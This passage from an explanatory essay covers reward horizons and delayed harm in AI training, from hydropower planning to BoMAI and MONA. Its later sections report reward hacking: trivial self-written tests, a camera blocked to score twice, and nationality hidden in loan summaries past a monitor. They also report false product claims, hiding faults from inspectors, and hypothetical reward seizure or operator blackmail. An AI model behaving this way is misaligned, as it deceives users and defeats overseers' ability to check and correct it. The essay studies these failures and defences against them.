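Higher effort made the code cleaner, and GPT-6 Astra's code was less verbose than the human average. But higher effort cost about three to four times as much and hardly changed the number of correct stages. A customer who compared only test results and prices would choose medium effort and get the messier code. These are single leaderboard entries, so small differences in correctness could be due to chance.

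The choice of measure can also change which model looks best. In *Claude Fable 5 takes top spot on Senior SWE-Bench*, Ehrenberg (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 solved 56.8% of the benchmark's software engineering tasks, ahead of Claude Fable 5 with 46.5%. When solutions also had to meet standards of design and taste, Fable 5 led with 29.1% and GPT-5.5 fell to 15.9%. Design standards are meant to predict how hard code will be to change later, but the benchmark does not test whether the approved solutions are in fact easier to change.

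Both benchmarks evaluate agents but don't train them. Many developers train coding models by rewarding code that passes tests, which would favour the same shortcuts, but neither benchmark shows how much of the messy code comes from that training.

### A company that doubled its output

The results from a mid-sized software company are more encouraging. In June 2025, its chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of pull requests per engineer. (A pull request is a proposed change to the code that others can review before it is added.) *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026 and found that monthly pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 to 44.3. Some of the researchers had also worked on the Cursor study.

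The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change fell slightly. In the one or two weeks after an AI-written change, its author was no more likely to open a bug fix in the same part of the company's code than to start a new feature there. The company's AI agents were not trained on the target, but its engineers knew about it and could have inflated their numbers by splitting work into smaller pieces. The typical pull request nearly doubled in size, which suggests they did not.

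Nine months after developers began using AI, they were still producing about 1.4 times as many pull requests as expected, whereas the gain in the open-source projects disappeared after two months. Output should have started to fall by then if technical debt were building up fast enough to cancel the benefit. He and colleagues also cite a controlled experiment in which developers found code written with AI help no harder to extend than other code.

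### Whether reversion is too short a measure

Developers usually reverse a change because it breaks something. They have much less reason to reverse code that works but is tangled, and it becomes difficult to remove once other code depends on it. A low reversal rate is therefore good evidence against sudden failures but weak evidence about how hard the code will be to maintain. He et al. call reversals and early bug fixes "short-horizon proxies" and say these measures cannot rule out a loss of quality.

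Rapid growth also makes the reversal rate look better. Suppose developers reverse 2% of changes, always three months after making them, and the number of changes doubles in that time. The reversals then make up only 1% of the current month's pull requests, although the code is no more reliable. To avoid this, researchers would have to follow each month's changes and count the ones that developers eventually reversed.

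Much of the company's AI-written code was also new when the study ended. The share of pull requests labelled as AI-written rose fastest after November 2025 and reached about 90% by April 2026, so many of those changes were less than six months old. AI use brought a clear gain in repositories created since 2022, but only a small and statistically uncertain gain in older repositories, where earlier design decisions have had more time to cause problems.

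Some measures in the study could be early signs of later problems. The number of bug-fix pull requests per developer grew 2.6 times, compared with 1.8 times for all pull requests, but the researchers could not tell whether developers were repairing new AI-written code or finally fixing old bugs. As automated reviewers took over, the share of pull requests with any human review also fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment fell from about 39% to 21%.

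The company's spending per developer on one AI coding tool rose about 20-fold between July 2025 and April 2026, while pull requests per developer rose about 1.7-fold. Developers may have given agents more of the work. But if the code were becoming harder to change, a company with no limit on AI spending might first see a higher cost per change rather than a fall in output. Comparing the cost of changing year-old AI-written code with that of changing similar human-written code would help distinguish these explanations.

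## Ways to charge an agent for what comes later

If a company can't wait a year to find out how much an agent's code will cost to maintain, it can include an estimate of that cost in the agent's score now. The estimate might be a value assigned to the final state, a forecast from early results or a simulation of the consequences. Each gives the agent a reason to avoid later costs, but only those the estimate includes. An agent that optimises the score will also benefit from any error in the estimate that favours it.

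### Pricing the water left in a reservoir

Hydropower planners have to decide how much water to use now and how much to keep. If they count only costs up to 31 December, the cheapest plan empties the reservoir by then. *Capacity planning of renewable energy systems using stochastic dual dynamic programming* (Hole, Philpott and Dowson, 2023) notes that planners can correct this with a cost or a constraint on the final reservoir level, but that the cost or constraint they choose changes which plan is best.

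Suppose a town needs 10 units of electricity a month and its reservoir holds enough water to generate 10 units. Gas plants can supply up to 6 units a month at $40 each, and oil plants supply the rest at $100 each. No rain will fall until the end of next month, when the reservoir refills. The plan covers only this month, and the planner values each unit of water left over at a fixed price.

| Price of leftover water | Water used this month | Fuel cost this month | Fuel cost next month | Total |
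|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 10 | $0 | $640 | $640 |
| $60 | 4 | $240 | $160 | $400 |
| $120 | 0 | $640 | $0 | $640 |

At a price of $60, the plan uses water to replace oil, which saves $100 a unit, but not to replace gas, which saves only $40. Any price between $40 and $100 gives the same plan, so the estimate doesn't have to be exact. At $120, the plan burns oil to save water that will be worth less than the oil. In this example, pricing the water too high wastes as much money as not pricing it at all.

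The model in *Management strategies for hydropower plants a simple dynamic programming approach* (2023) has a similar bias. It plans a year of production and penalizes any water missing from the dam at the end by the profit that water could have earned at the turbine's design speed, ignoring running costs. The paper acknowledges that this penalty is larger than anything the plant could gain by using the water. The best strategy therefore always ends with a full dam.

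Planners can also make a plan longer than they need and ignore its ending. In Brazil, they have added five years to a five-year plan and given the water left after ten years no value. The plan may still empty the reservoirs, but only in the added years, when nobody follows it. This works if the deadline distorts only the last part of the plan, which is the case where the turnpike property holds.

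### When the price depends on a bad forecast

In practice, planners calculate the price of stored water, called the water value, from the future fuel costs that one more unit would save. The water value therefore depends on how much rain they expect. If the town's planner expected next month's rain to cover all demand, it would set the water value at zero and empty the reservoir. If the rain then failed to come, the town would pay $640 instead of $400.

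*How optimistic inflow forecasts distort dispatch, prices, and contracts* (Brigatto, Street and Dias Garcia, 2026) describes this problem in Brazil, where hydropower supplied about 58% of electricity in 2025. The official forecasting model expects river flows to return to their long-term average, so it is too optimistic during long droughts. From 2013 to 2021 it systematically overestimated the water flowing into reservoirs, and the official plans kept postponing the use of fuel-burning plants. The grid operator repeatedly had to override those plans with emergency measures, which cost consumers more than $3.8 billion in the 2021 crisis alone.

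The historical record can't show how much of this the forecasts caused, because nobody ran the same system with unbiased ones. Brigatto and colleagues therefore compared two simulated policies that differed only in the forecasts used to develop them. Under the same rainfall, the policy based on optimistic forecasts led to emptier reservoirs, later use of fuel-burning plants in the dry season and higher expected costs. They also proved, for a simplified system, that an optimistic forecast never reduces the water the best plan uses in the first period and may increase it.

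The error can go unnoticed for years because a wrong price for water does little harm when water is plentiful. In wet years, the optimistic policy may even do better than the cautious one. Brigatto and colleagues warn that a series of wet years can build confidence in a biased forecast until a drought exposes the bias. Similarly, a terminal value that has worked well in ordinary conditions may fail when later losses are unusually large.

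### Terminal costs in model predictive control

Model predictive control is a method for running machines and industrial processes. The controller plans a fixed number of steps ahead, carries out the first step, observes the new state and plans again. The end of the plan moves forward each time, so the controller never reaches it. But planning only a few steps ahead can still distort the controller's choice of first step.

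In Grüne's example, a number doubles at each step and the controller has to keep it between −2 and 2. Suppose an adjustment of u carries a penalty of u², the number starts at 0.5 and the controller plans two steps ahead. It does nothing at first, because the number would stay within bounds until the end of the plan without any adjustment. After that it has to act at every step, and the number settles near 1.33, where holding it in place adds a penalty of about 1.8 at every later step.

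A terminal cost fixes this. From a number x, the smallest total cost of keeping it within bounds forever is 3x². If the controller adds 3x² for the number at the end of its plan, it needs to look only one step ahead, since it minimises

u² + 3(2x + u)²

The best adjustment is u = −1.5x, which halves the number at each step. Starting from 0.5, the total cost over all future steps is 0.75. If the terminal cost is a hundred times too high, at 300x², the controller drives the number almost to zero in one step, and the total cost rises to about 1.0, a third above the minimum. Unlike in the reservoir example, setting the terminal cost too high here does much less harm than leaving it out.

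The exact terminal cost is seldom so easy to find. *Two-Stage Dual Dynamic Programming with Application to Nonlinear Hydro Scheduling* (2019) controls two connected reservoirs and values their remaining water at the energy it holds times the average electricity price over the planning period. Water in the upper reservoir is worth more because it can also pass through the lower one. With this terminal cost, the controller should release water mainly when electricity costs more than average. But the average covers only the planning period, so a price rise expected later would not affect the value of the water.

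Partial-episode bootstrapping also uses a terminal value, but the agent learns it from experience. The closing reserve that Bansal and colleagues added to SMB Bench is a terminal value set by hand by the designers. Both methods can account only for later effects that can be inferred from the final state.

### Forecasting late results from early ones

When no one can observe the final state's value, researchers sometimes predict a late result from several early ones. *The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for doing this with two datasets. The first comes from an experiment in which some people received a treatment, such as job training, but researchers have measured only the early results. The second contains other people's early and late results, but not whether they received the treatment.

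The surrogate index is the late result Y that the second dataset predicts for someone with early results s and background characteristics x:

index(s, x) = E[Y | S = s, X = x]

Researchers calculate the index for everyone in the experiment and estimate the late effect as the difference between the treated and untreated groups' averages. Suppose smaller classes raise maths scores by 4 points and reading scores by 2. If older records link each maths point to a rise of 0.5 percentage points in the graduation rate and each reading point to a rise of 0.25, the estimated effect on graduation is 4 × 0.5 + 2 × 0.25 = 2.5 percentage points.

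The method makes three assumptions:

- **Unconfoundedness:** after adjusting for background characteristics, the treated and untreated groups are comparable, as they are when researchers assign people at random.
- **Surrogacy:** the early results carry the treatment's whole effect on the late result. Once researchers know someone's early results and background, knowing whether that person received the treatment tells them nothing more about the late result.
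- **Comparability:** early results predict the late result equally well in both datasets.

Surrogacy is the most doubtful of the three assumptions. For example, smaller classes might raise later earnings by improving social skills, which test scores do not fully measure. Researchers can't test surrogacy with these two datasets because neither contains both the treatment and the late result.

The method worked well in a job-training programme in California. Athey and colleagues had nine years of results, but set aside the later ones for the Riverside site and tried to predict them. Using data from three other sites, they found that the first six quarters were enough to estimate the effect on average employment over the nine years. The standard error was 35% smaller than with the actual later results, because the index leaves out random events in later years. This precision depends on the assumptions,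 and if surrogacy fails, the index can give a precise but wrong estimate.

The index was also more useful than raw early results in a business experiment. In *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020), researchers chose which customers to target by predicting revenue over 18 months. The index soon gave estimates of the treatment's effect that matched those from actual 18-month revenue. When the researchers instead chose customers by revenue in the first one to six months, they detected no improvement over the company's existing policy.

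### What happens when an agent optimises the forecast

An index learned from past data can fail once someone tries to raise it. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a workshop of specialists in online experiments. Past tests might show that people who are active after 7 days tend to be active after 60. If a team then sends everyone a notification every seven days, 7-day activity rises but may no longer predict 60-day activity.

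Suppose 60% of the users who return on day 7 are still active on day 60, compared with 20% of the others. A notification raises the share who return on day 7 from 50% to 70%. The index predicts that activity on day 60 will rise from 40% to 48%. But if people were returning because they liked the service, and the notification doesn't make them like it more, activity stays at 40%. If the notification annoys some users into leaving, activity falls. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) uses the term "surrogate paradox" for a rise in early engagement combined with a fall in later retention.

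The warehouse repair system could make an index unreliable in the same way. If past belts that worked on day 30 usually lasted another year, "working on day 30" would predict later costs well. A system trained to maximise that measure could patch every belt. A patch affects the belt's future in a way that the day-30 check doesn't capture, so surrogacy fails. Comparability also fails, because few belts in the old records had been patched just to pass the check.

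Sign reversals are uncommon in ordinary product tests. Most participants in the workshop, who came from 15 online platforms and four universities, did not consider them a widespread problem. Sigerson and colleagues cite an analysis of 200 Netflix tests in which the two-week decision would have matched the two-month decision 95% of the time. They list content quality, pricing and aggressive charging in games as areas where reversals are more common. These results come from changes that engineers proposed, usually for reasons other than exploiting the forecast. An agent that searches thousands of actions for the highest forecast is more likely to find the ones where the sign reverses.

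Adding more early measures could close some of these gaps, but the participants generally preferred simple forecasts they could explain. They also preferred to learn how early measures relate to later outcomes from experiments rather than from users' ordinary behaviour. People with more free time, for instance, may use a service more both now and later, but getting someone to use it more today won't give them more free time. In a 21-month advertising experiment at Pandora, many methods based on ordinary behaviour gave biased estimates of the long-term effect, and some got its direction wrong.

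### Showing raters the consequences

Raters who judge a chatbot's advice immediately have to guess how well it will work out, and the chatbot can influence that guess. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tried to remove this influence by simulating what happens after the advice and asking for a rating only then. They call the method reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation.

In the main test, a chatbot helped users choose between three products. The chatbot could see each product's price and eight features, while the user had to ask about them. A user might need a television with 8K resolution. A larger language model played the user, decided what to buy, and chose which service it preferred from pairs of conversations. It made this comparison either straight after the decision or, in another version, after learning whether the product met the user's needs.

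The researchers scored the real outcome separately. Buying nothing scored 0 and buying an unsuitable product scored −1. For a suitable product, the score was the lowest price at which the user could have met the requirement, divided by the price paid.

| Training of Llama-2-7B | Satisfaction, from −1 to 1 | Real outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate ratings | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| Ratings after simulated consequences | 0.41 | 0.18 |

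During training on immediate ratings, satisfaction rose while the real outcome got worse. In one example, the chatbot trained this way falsely told a customer that two televisions had 8K resolution. The chatbot trained with simulated consequences said that none of them did.

Liang and colleagues then tested another model with 200 people in ten shopping scenarios. Straight after deciding, people rated the two chatbots almost equally, at 3.74 out of 5 for the one trained on immediate ratings and 3.69 for the other. Once they learned what they had bought, they rated the first 2.65 and the second 3.71. Measured by whether they chose to return their purchase, 64% regretted it with the first chatbot and 23% with the second. The immediate ratings alone would have shown no important difference.

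The simulation did not need a stronger model than the chatbot's own. When that small model simulated the consequences, the real outcome still averaged 0.12, compared with 0.18 for the larger simulator. Liang and colleagues argue that errors in the simulation matter less than errors in a user's expectations, because the chatbot can't change the simulation by making false promises. This is true only if the simulator's input excludes the chatbot's claims. Even then, a chatbot could learn to exploit a mistake the simulator makes consistently.

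Shopping is an easy case because the simulation only has to show whether a product has a given feature. Predicting whether a message will damage a relationship is much harder, and Liang and colleagues acknowledge that longer chains of events may need a more elaborate simulation. The participants also did not have to live with a bad purchase.

The simulation also has a horizon of its own. If it covers N steps, Liang and colleagues show that the comparison between two policies can be wrong by up to

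γᴺ⁺¹(r_max − r_min) / (1 − γ)

where r_max and r_min are the largest and smallest possible rewards at each step. With γ = 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1, the possible error is about 36 after 100 steps and 0.65 after 500. In the warehouse, a simulation that stopped on day 35 would show the patched belt still working and would reward the patch.

### Rewarding an agent for keeping future tasks possible

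A designer who can't predict the later harms might still reward the agent for leaving its surroundings usable. In *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020) imagine that the agent will get a second, unknown task after the first, without a reset in between. If it breaks a vase on its way across a room, it can no longer do any later task that needs the vase.

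The extra reward in state s is

β D(s) Σ F(i)Vᵢ(s)

where F(i) is the probability of future task i, and Vᵢ(s) is γⁿ if the agent would need n steps to complete it. A task that has become impossible has a value of 0. The number β sets how much future tasks matter compared with the current one. D(s) is 1 when the current task ends and 1 − γ before then, since the agent treats every step as possibly the last.

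Suppose there are two equally likely future tasks, each five steps away and worth a reward of 1, and only one needs the vase. With γ = 0.9, the expected discounted reward from the future task is 0.59 if the vase is intact and 0.30 if it is broken. Because breaking the vase lowers this reward, the designer doesn't have to list vases among the things to protect.

#### The incentive to interfere

This reward created a new problem. In one test, a sushi dish moved along a conveyor belt towards a person who would eat it. Once eaten, the sushi would be unavailable for future tasks, so the agent took it off the belt.

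Krakovna and colleagues removed this incentive by comparing the agent with an imaginary one that had done nothing since the start. If the real agent needs n steps to complete a future task and the imaginary one needs m, the task is worth γ raised to the larger of n and m. The person would have eaten the sushi if the agent had done nothing, so saving it no longer earns a reward.

Tests of the method used small grid worlds. In two of them, the shortest route broke a vase or pushed a box into a corner for good. In another, the agent had to collect coins without getting two boxes stuck. The tests also included a simpler reward for being able to return to the starting state. The table gives the average number of unwanted effects per episode.

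| Extra reward | Sushi | Vase | One box | Two boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Being able to return to the start | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Future tasks | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Future tasks, compared with doing nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The reward for returning to the start failed when the task itself required a permanent change, because the agent then lost the reward whatever else it did. The full method avoided every unwanted effect, but the exact calculation ran out of memory on a puzzle with three boxes. On that puzzle, a neural network that approximated the method reduced the average number of unwanted effects from 3 to about 1. The proof that the method removes the incentive to interfere covers only environments without randomness.

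#### Delayed damage and upkeep

How a method handles delayed harm depends on when the imaginary agent stops acting. In another example, an agent opens a door to leave a house, and the wind will knock over a vase if the door stays open. Some earlier methods compared each action with doing nothing from that step on. Once the door is open, doing nothing leads to a broken vase, so the agent has no reason to close it. Krakovna and colleagues compare with doing nothing from the start, in which case the door would have stayed shut, so the agent does better to close it.

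The same comparison makes the method unsuitable for maintenance, because it discourages an agent from causing damage but doesn't encourage it to prevent damage that would happen anyway. If the warehouse system did nothing, the worn belt would tear, and tasks that need the belt would be hard to complete. Since the method compares the system's actions with that imaginary case, the system earns no more for replacing the belt than for patching it.

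Designers also have to decide what counts as doing nothing, which is unclear for an agent that already runs a business. The future tasks in these tests were equally likely, so a vital machine could count no more than an ornament. The reward also depends on the agent's own ability to complete later tasks, as *Be Considerate* (2021) points out, so the agent loses no reward for harming someone else unless the harm interferes with those tasks.

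### Hiding the end date

A designer could also make the end of an episode unpredictable, so that the agent can't predict when penalties will stop counting. If an episode continues with probability p after each step, the agent receives a reward k steps away with probability pᵏ, so p has the same effect on the expected total reward as a discount factor.

In the example with a benefit of 1 and a cost of 5 ten steps later, the agent therefore refuses the harmful action only if p is above about 0.85. At p = 0.99, episodes last 100 steps on average and the agent refuses the action at every step. With a fixed limit of 100 steps, it would take the action at each of the last ten steps.

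An uncertain end also exposes the agent to some delayed penalties that a fixed limit would always cut off. A penalty that comes 150 steps after the action always falls outside a 100-step episode. If the episode instead continues after each step with probability p = 0.99, the penalty has a 22% chance of arriving before the end, which is just enough to deter the agent. If the penalty comes 200 steps later, the chance falls to 13% and the agent takes the action at every opportunity. The horizon effect remains, but it is spread over the whole episode instead of concentrated at the end.

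The chance that an episode ends has to be the same at every step. If episodes last anywhere from 90 to 110 steps, no more than five steps remain at step 105, and an agent that tracks the step count can act on that. A constant chance avoids this but makes episode lengths vary widely. If the chance of continuing at each step is p = 0.99, about 63% of episodes last no more than 100 steps, while one in a hundred lasts more than about 460. This variation adds noise to the agent's returns, and the environment has to be able to keep running.

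Hole and colleagues use the same idea to plan New Zealand's electricity system. Their model loops through the seasons, with a chance of stopping after each step, so they no longer have to choose a price for the water left at the end. They still have to choose the probability of continuing, which determines how much a drought far in the future matters.

### Waiting longer

The most direct remedy is to measure for longer, but this delays the result and usually makes it noisier. Suppose each warehouse has one worn belt, and patching the belt instead of replacing it ends up costing $500 more, because the patched belt tears on day 40. Other repairs make monthly spending vary randomly, with a standard deviation of $1,000. An operator who compares two months of spending would need 64 warehouses that patch and 64 that replace for the $500 loss to equal two standard errors. Over a year, the random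 variation accumulates while the loss stays at $500, so the operator would need 384 warehouses in each group and wait six times as long.

A window just longer than the delay is therefore much less demanding than a very long one, but choosing it requires knowing roughly when the harm will appear. Sigerson and colleagues report that a change in how a social media service ranks content may take about a month to show half of its long-term effect on daily use. Other effects take much longer. When Facebook removed some of its quality controls for a random group of users, their activity was higher after a month, with about 0.4% more posts and other items viewed, but lower after two years.

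Companies also tend to stop a test early if its effect is large, and they keep the longest tests for their most important changes. Long tests may therefore provide little evidence about ordinary changes or about harmful ones that a company ended quickly. During a long test, engineers also have to maintain an old version of the product, and some users go without improvements.

Even a few long tests can show whether a forecast from early results is reliable. The workshop participants agreed that such tests were often worth running. However, a forecast that works for changes to notifications may fail for changes to ranking. For a trained agent, the test should track the long-term results of the actions it learned while optimising the forecast, because those actions are the most likely to exploit the forecast's errors.

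## The safety case for keeping horizons short

A longer scoring period gives an agent a reason to avoid delayed harm, but it also lets the agent gain from plans that take a long time to work, including plans that nobody intended. Suppose the warehouse repair system could spend $200 to hide minor faults from inspectors and save $50 a month in repairs that the inspectors would otherwise have ordered. This would reduce its total spending only if the scoring period were longer than four months. The staff who work beside the faulty machines bear the risk, so it never appears in the system's spending.

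| Scoring period | Patching the belt | Hiding faults from inspectors |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | Saves $400 | Costs $150 |
| 12 months | Costs $500 | Saves $400 |

Over 30 days, the system scores better by patching the belt and worse by hiding faults. Over 12 months, both results reverse, because the 30-day score leaves out both the later tear in the belt and the later gains from hiding faults. Some safety researchers want to keep horizons short so that slow schemes like hiding faults gain the system nothing.

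### An agent in a sealed room

Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019) argue in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* that a very capable agent maximising reward over a long future might do best by seizing control of whatever supplies the reward and stopping people from interfering. They designed an agent, Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence (BoMAI), that would gain nothing by doing this.

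BoMAI runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. It prints text on a screen, and the operator types back a reply and a reward between 0 and 1. No information can leave while the door is shut. If the operator presses the button to open the door, the episode ends before the door moves, and every remaining step earns 0. The agent chooses its actions only to maximise reward in the current episode. It can influence the outside world only through an operator who has left the room, and by then the rewards for that episode are fixed.

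The computer stores those rewards in memory that someone could later change, which leaves a loophole. The agent might suppose that its real reward is the stored number, and try to trick the operator into starting an outside process that eventually changes that number. If nobody has ever tampered with the memory, this hypothesis fits the agent's experience as well as the correct one does.

Cohen and colleagues therefore make the agent favour hypotheses that need little memory to predict what happens during an episode. Other things being equal, a hypothesis that needs ℓ cells of memory starts with a weight proportional to βˡ, where β is between 0 and 1. At β = 0.5, ten extra cells divide the weight by about a thousand. A hypothesis that tracks events outside the room during the episode should need more cells than one that treats the outside world as frozen until the door opens.

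They prove that BoMAI eventually earns at least as much reward as a human mentor, who chooses the actions in some episodes, but less and less often. For safety, they also prove that as β approaches 0, the probability approaches 1 that, from some episode onwards, the agent always plans with a "benign" hypothesis. In a benign hypothesis, the agent's actions can't affect the current episode's rewards by way of the outside world.

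These proofs need strong assumptions. The agent's hypotheses must include the true description of the world, which means the algorithm needs far too much computation to run. No information may leak from the room, and nobody may have tampered with the computer. Any accurate hypothesis that isn't benign must also use more memory than the true one.

Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2021), in *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory*, looked for evidence for that last assumption in ten simulated control tasks. For each task, they took the smallest neural network among the agents that scored above the median. Tasks with more variables tended to need wider networks, but two walking tasks with 24 variables each had widths of 400 and 1,600, so difficulty seems to matter as well as the number of variables. They call the evidence preliminary, and it doesn't test the case they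 need, in which one environment contains another plus irrelevant surroundings.

The safety result also holds only eventually. Cohen and colleagues expect the agent to learn early on that an open door means no more reward, long before it knows enough about the outside world to make elaborate plans there, but their argument for this is informal.

### Harm after the door opens

BoMAI has no reason to cause or prevent harm outside the room. If the operator asks how to repair a conveyor belt, the agent gains by giving a convincing answer. A correct answer earns more reward only if the operator can tell that it is correct. A badly repaired belt may tear weeks after the door opens, when the reward can no longer change.

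Cohen and colleagues think people could correct such failures by trial and error. Once a faulty answer came to light, a better-informed team could start a new episode and ask for the strongest argument against the next proposal. They worry more about blackmail, in which the agent threatens damage outside unless the operator gives it a high reward. The agent would have no incentive to call the threat off afterwards. They argue that the operator could defeat the threat by doing nothing once outside, since the agent has no other way to act there. That would work against a threat the operator recognises, but not against bad advice that looks good, because advice is useful only if someone acts on it.

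The 2021 paper proposes a variant in which the agent again takes later events into account. At the end of an episode, the operator reads a description of a possible event and states a probability p that it will happen. The agent's score is log p if the event happens and log(1 − p) if it doesn't. If the conversation raises p from 0.5 to 0.9 for an event that does happen, the score rises from −0.69 to −0.11. The agent predicts the outcome from a record of earlier events instead of waiting for the event, and it makes this prediction as if its own actions can't change the record. It therefore has a reason to inform the operator about the future but no reason to rig the outcome.

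### How MONA works

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) also separate judging the future from gaining by it, but they leave the judging to an overseer. Their method, Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA), was developed at Google DeepMind and works with existing language models.

It is meant to stop multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high score through an undesired strategy that needs at least two steps working together. A MONA agent in state s learns to choose the action a that maximises

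rᴵ(s, a) + rᴬ(s, a)

where rᴵ is the immediate reward and rᴬ is the overseer's approval, an estimate of how much the action improves later prospects. Training repeats three steps:

1. The agent takes one action.
2. The overseer scores the immediate result and judges how useful the action will be later, without seeing what actually follows.
3. The training algorithm updates the agent on that total alone, and no reward from a later step counts towards the action.

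Each step is in effect a one-step episode that ends in termination. The approval rᴬ replaces γV(s′) in the usual update target, so it is a terminal value that comes from someone's judgement instead of the agent's experience.

For the worn conveyor belt, patching saves $400 immediately. If the overseer expects $900 of later damage, the total is −$500 and the agent learns to replace the belt. If the overseer wrongly expects the patch to hold, the total is +$400 and the agent learns to patch, no matter how many belts tear later.

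Farquhar and colleagues prove that a MONA agent has an incentive to influence its current reward and approval, but not later ones. The agent can still gain by misleading the overseer about the current action. They also show that if the approval matches the future reward an expert would earn from the next state, the trained agent does at least as well as the expert.

### Experiments on code, loans and a blocked camera

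In the first experiment, Gemini 1.5 Flash, a language model, wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. It earned a small reward if the tests were correct, whether or not they covered the problem, and a larger one for passing them. Trained in the ordinary way, the model was writing trivial tests after about 500 training steps. For a sorting problem, it wrote the same test ten times, using a list that was already in order, and then a program that returned the list unchanged. The MONA agent earned less reward in training but did better on separate, high-quality tests. The result held across ten training runs of each method. (The prompt told the model to be a bad programmer, since it otherwise had little left to learn, and Farquhar and colleagues think this affected what it explored.)

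The second experiment tested for hidden messages. The model summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected the loan using only its summary. In the invented data, the applicant's finances predicted the rewarded decision 70% of the time, and nationality predicted it every time. A right decision earned a reward of 1 and a wrong one −1, so an agent that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

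The ordinary agent scored above this limit because it had learned to describe the same finances more negatively for English applicants than for Welsh ones. A monitor that looked for references to nationality found almost none. When the researchers swapped the nationalities, the agent's score fell sharply. The MONA agent scored about 0.4, and the swap did not change its score. Its first step was not rewarded for helping the second, so it had no incentive to encode the applicant's nationality in its descriptions.

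The third experiment, Camera Dropbox, used a four-by-four grid in which an agent pushes boxes into a hole for a reward of 1 each. A camera ends the episode when it sees a box go in, so the agent is meant to deliver only one. But the agent can block the camera with one box and then push both in. Each step carries a penalty of 0.01 and episodes last at most 50 steps, so the extra steps always lose less reward than the second box adds.

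With accurate approval, an agent that looked one step ahead did the task as intended, while agents with long horizons blocked the camera. When the researchers added random errors to the approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task reliably, but even with large errors some horizons gave good results without any hacking. When they started MONA training from a policy that always blocked the camera, the agent unlearned the trick about as quickly as a new agent learned the task. This is good evidence that MONA changes what training rewards and doesn't merely keep the agent from discovering the trick.

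### Approval that depends on results

The overseer's judgement has to come from foresight. Farquhar and colleagues tried another kind of approval in the loan task, where a frozen copy of the model made the decision and the result of that decision determined the reward for the summary. The agent soon learned to use a tone that influenced the frozen copy's decisions, and nationality affected them again.

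Farquhar and colleagues rank ways of giving approval by how much each depends on outcomes. The safest and most restrictive is for overseers to approve only steps that would help them finish the task themselves. Asking overseers to predict how useful an action will be is less restrictive, since people can often judge a plan they couldn't have devised. A prediction market might foresee even more, but its traders could notice a hidden signal in a loan summary and correctly predict a high reward without mentioning the trick. The method that depends most on outcomes is to run the whole task and reward each step by the final result, which is ordinary reinforcement learning. Because hindsight feedback depends on actual outcomes, Farquhar and colleagues consider foresight safer for future systems that surpass people.

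### What MONA costs and what it can't guarantee

A MONA agent won't learn a good strategy if its overseer can't see why it is good. The standard example is Move 37, which the program AlphaGo played against the Go champion Lee Sedol. Top players first took it for a blunder and later judged it brilliant. An overseer scoring each move by foresight would probably have given it a low score. In 2025 Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA on the systems of the time, because developers could still detect and correct most reward hacking. They proposed it for more capable agents, which might learn to evade the monitors that developers train them against.

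MONA does not prevent undesired behaviour that earns reward within a single step, such as flattering a user or hard-coding the answers that tests expect. Developers therefore have to keep each step small enough for an overseer to judge.

MONA also doesn't guarantee that an agent will avoid multi-step hacks. An overseer might approve of the first part of a harmful plan for some other reason, so the agent could stumble on the plan. For instance, if the overseer approved of moving a box in front of the camera to clear the floor, the agent could then get an immediate reward for the second box. Farquhar and colleagues think such accidents are much less dangerous than a search for harmful plans. They also warn that a model may have picked up aims elsewhere in its training that MONA neither rewards nor removes.

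A shorter horizon doesn't always mean less reward. In one small example from the paper, an agent that looks one step ahead earns 91 in total, while one that looks two steps ahead takes a different path and earns −91. This is one reason the paper could not prove a general rule linking horizon length to safety.

### Replacing the perfect overseer

The main Camera Dropbox results relied on approval calculated from a policy that already did the task correctly. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, tested an overseer that had to learn. Two simple classifiers estimated how likely an action was to belong to intended behaviour and how likely it was to belong to hacking. The reward was the difference between the two estimates.

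| Training | Blocked the camera and scored twice | Did the task as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with a perfect overseer | 0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with a learned overseer, best run | 0% | 11.9% |

The first two rows come from data that Farquhar and colleagues released, which Heath checked without retraining the agents. The zero hacking rate with the learned overseer is weak evidence of safety, because that agent trained for only 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, and Heath ran most settings only once. As Heath points out, an agent that fails at everything has no opportunity to hack. With longer training, the agent might learn to do the task, or it might learn to hack.

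### Who should look ahead

| Training | Later harm the overseer foresees | Later harm the overseer misses | A slow scheme nobody intended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short horizon, no approval | Not penalised | Not penalised | Earns nothing |
| Short horizon with approval | Penalised | Not penalised | Earns nothing unless the overseer approves of its steps |
| Long horizon | Penalised if it lowers the score | Penalised if it lowers the score | Rewarded if it raises the score |

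The choice of horizon depends on which mistake would be worse. Torn belts are costly, but they show up in the accounts and an operator can replace them. A long-horizon agent would learn from them even if no engineer knew why the patches failed. A long horizon makes sense where the score captures most of the later harm and people can undo the rest. The case for a short horizon is stronger where an agent could hide the damage or make it permanent, since scoring the agent over a longer period would then reward concealment as well as good maintenance.

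Under MONA, the overseer has to discover that patches fail. If the overseer marks down patches because the agent's own patched belts tore, the outcomes of the agent's actions still affect its training, but more slowly. An agent trained over many months might then gain by hiding torn belts, much as an outer loop can create incentives that cross episodes. Engineers could avoid most of this by testing patches on belts that the agent doesn't control, but they would have to suspect the patches before they thought of running the test.
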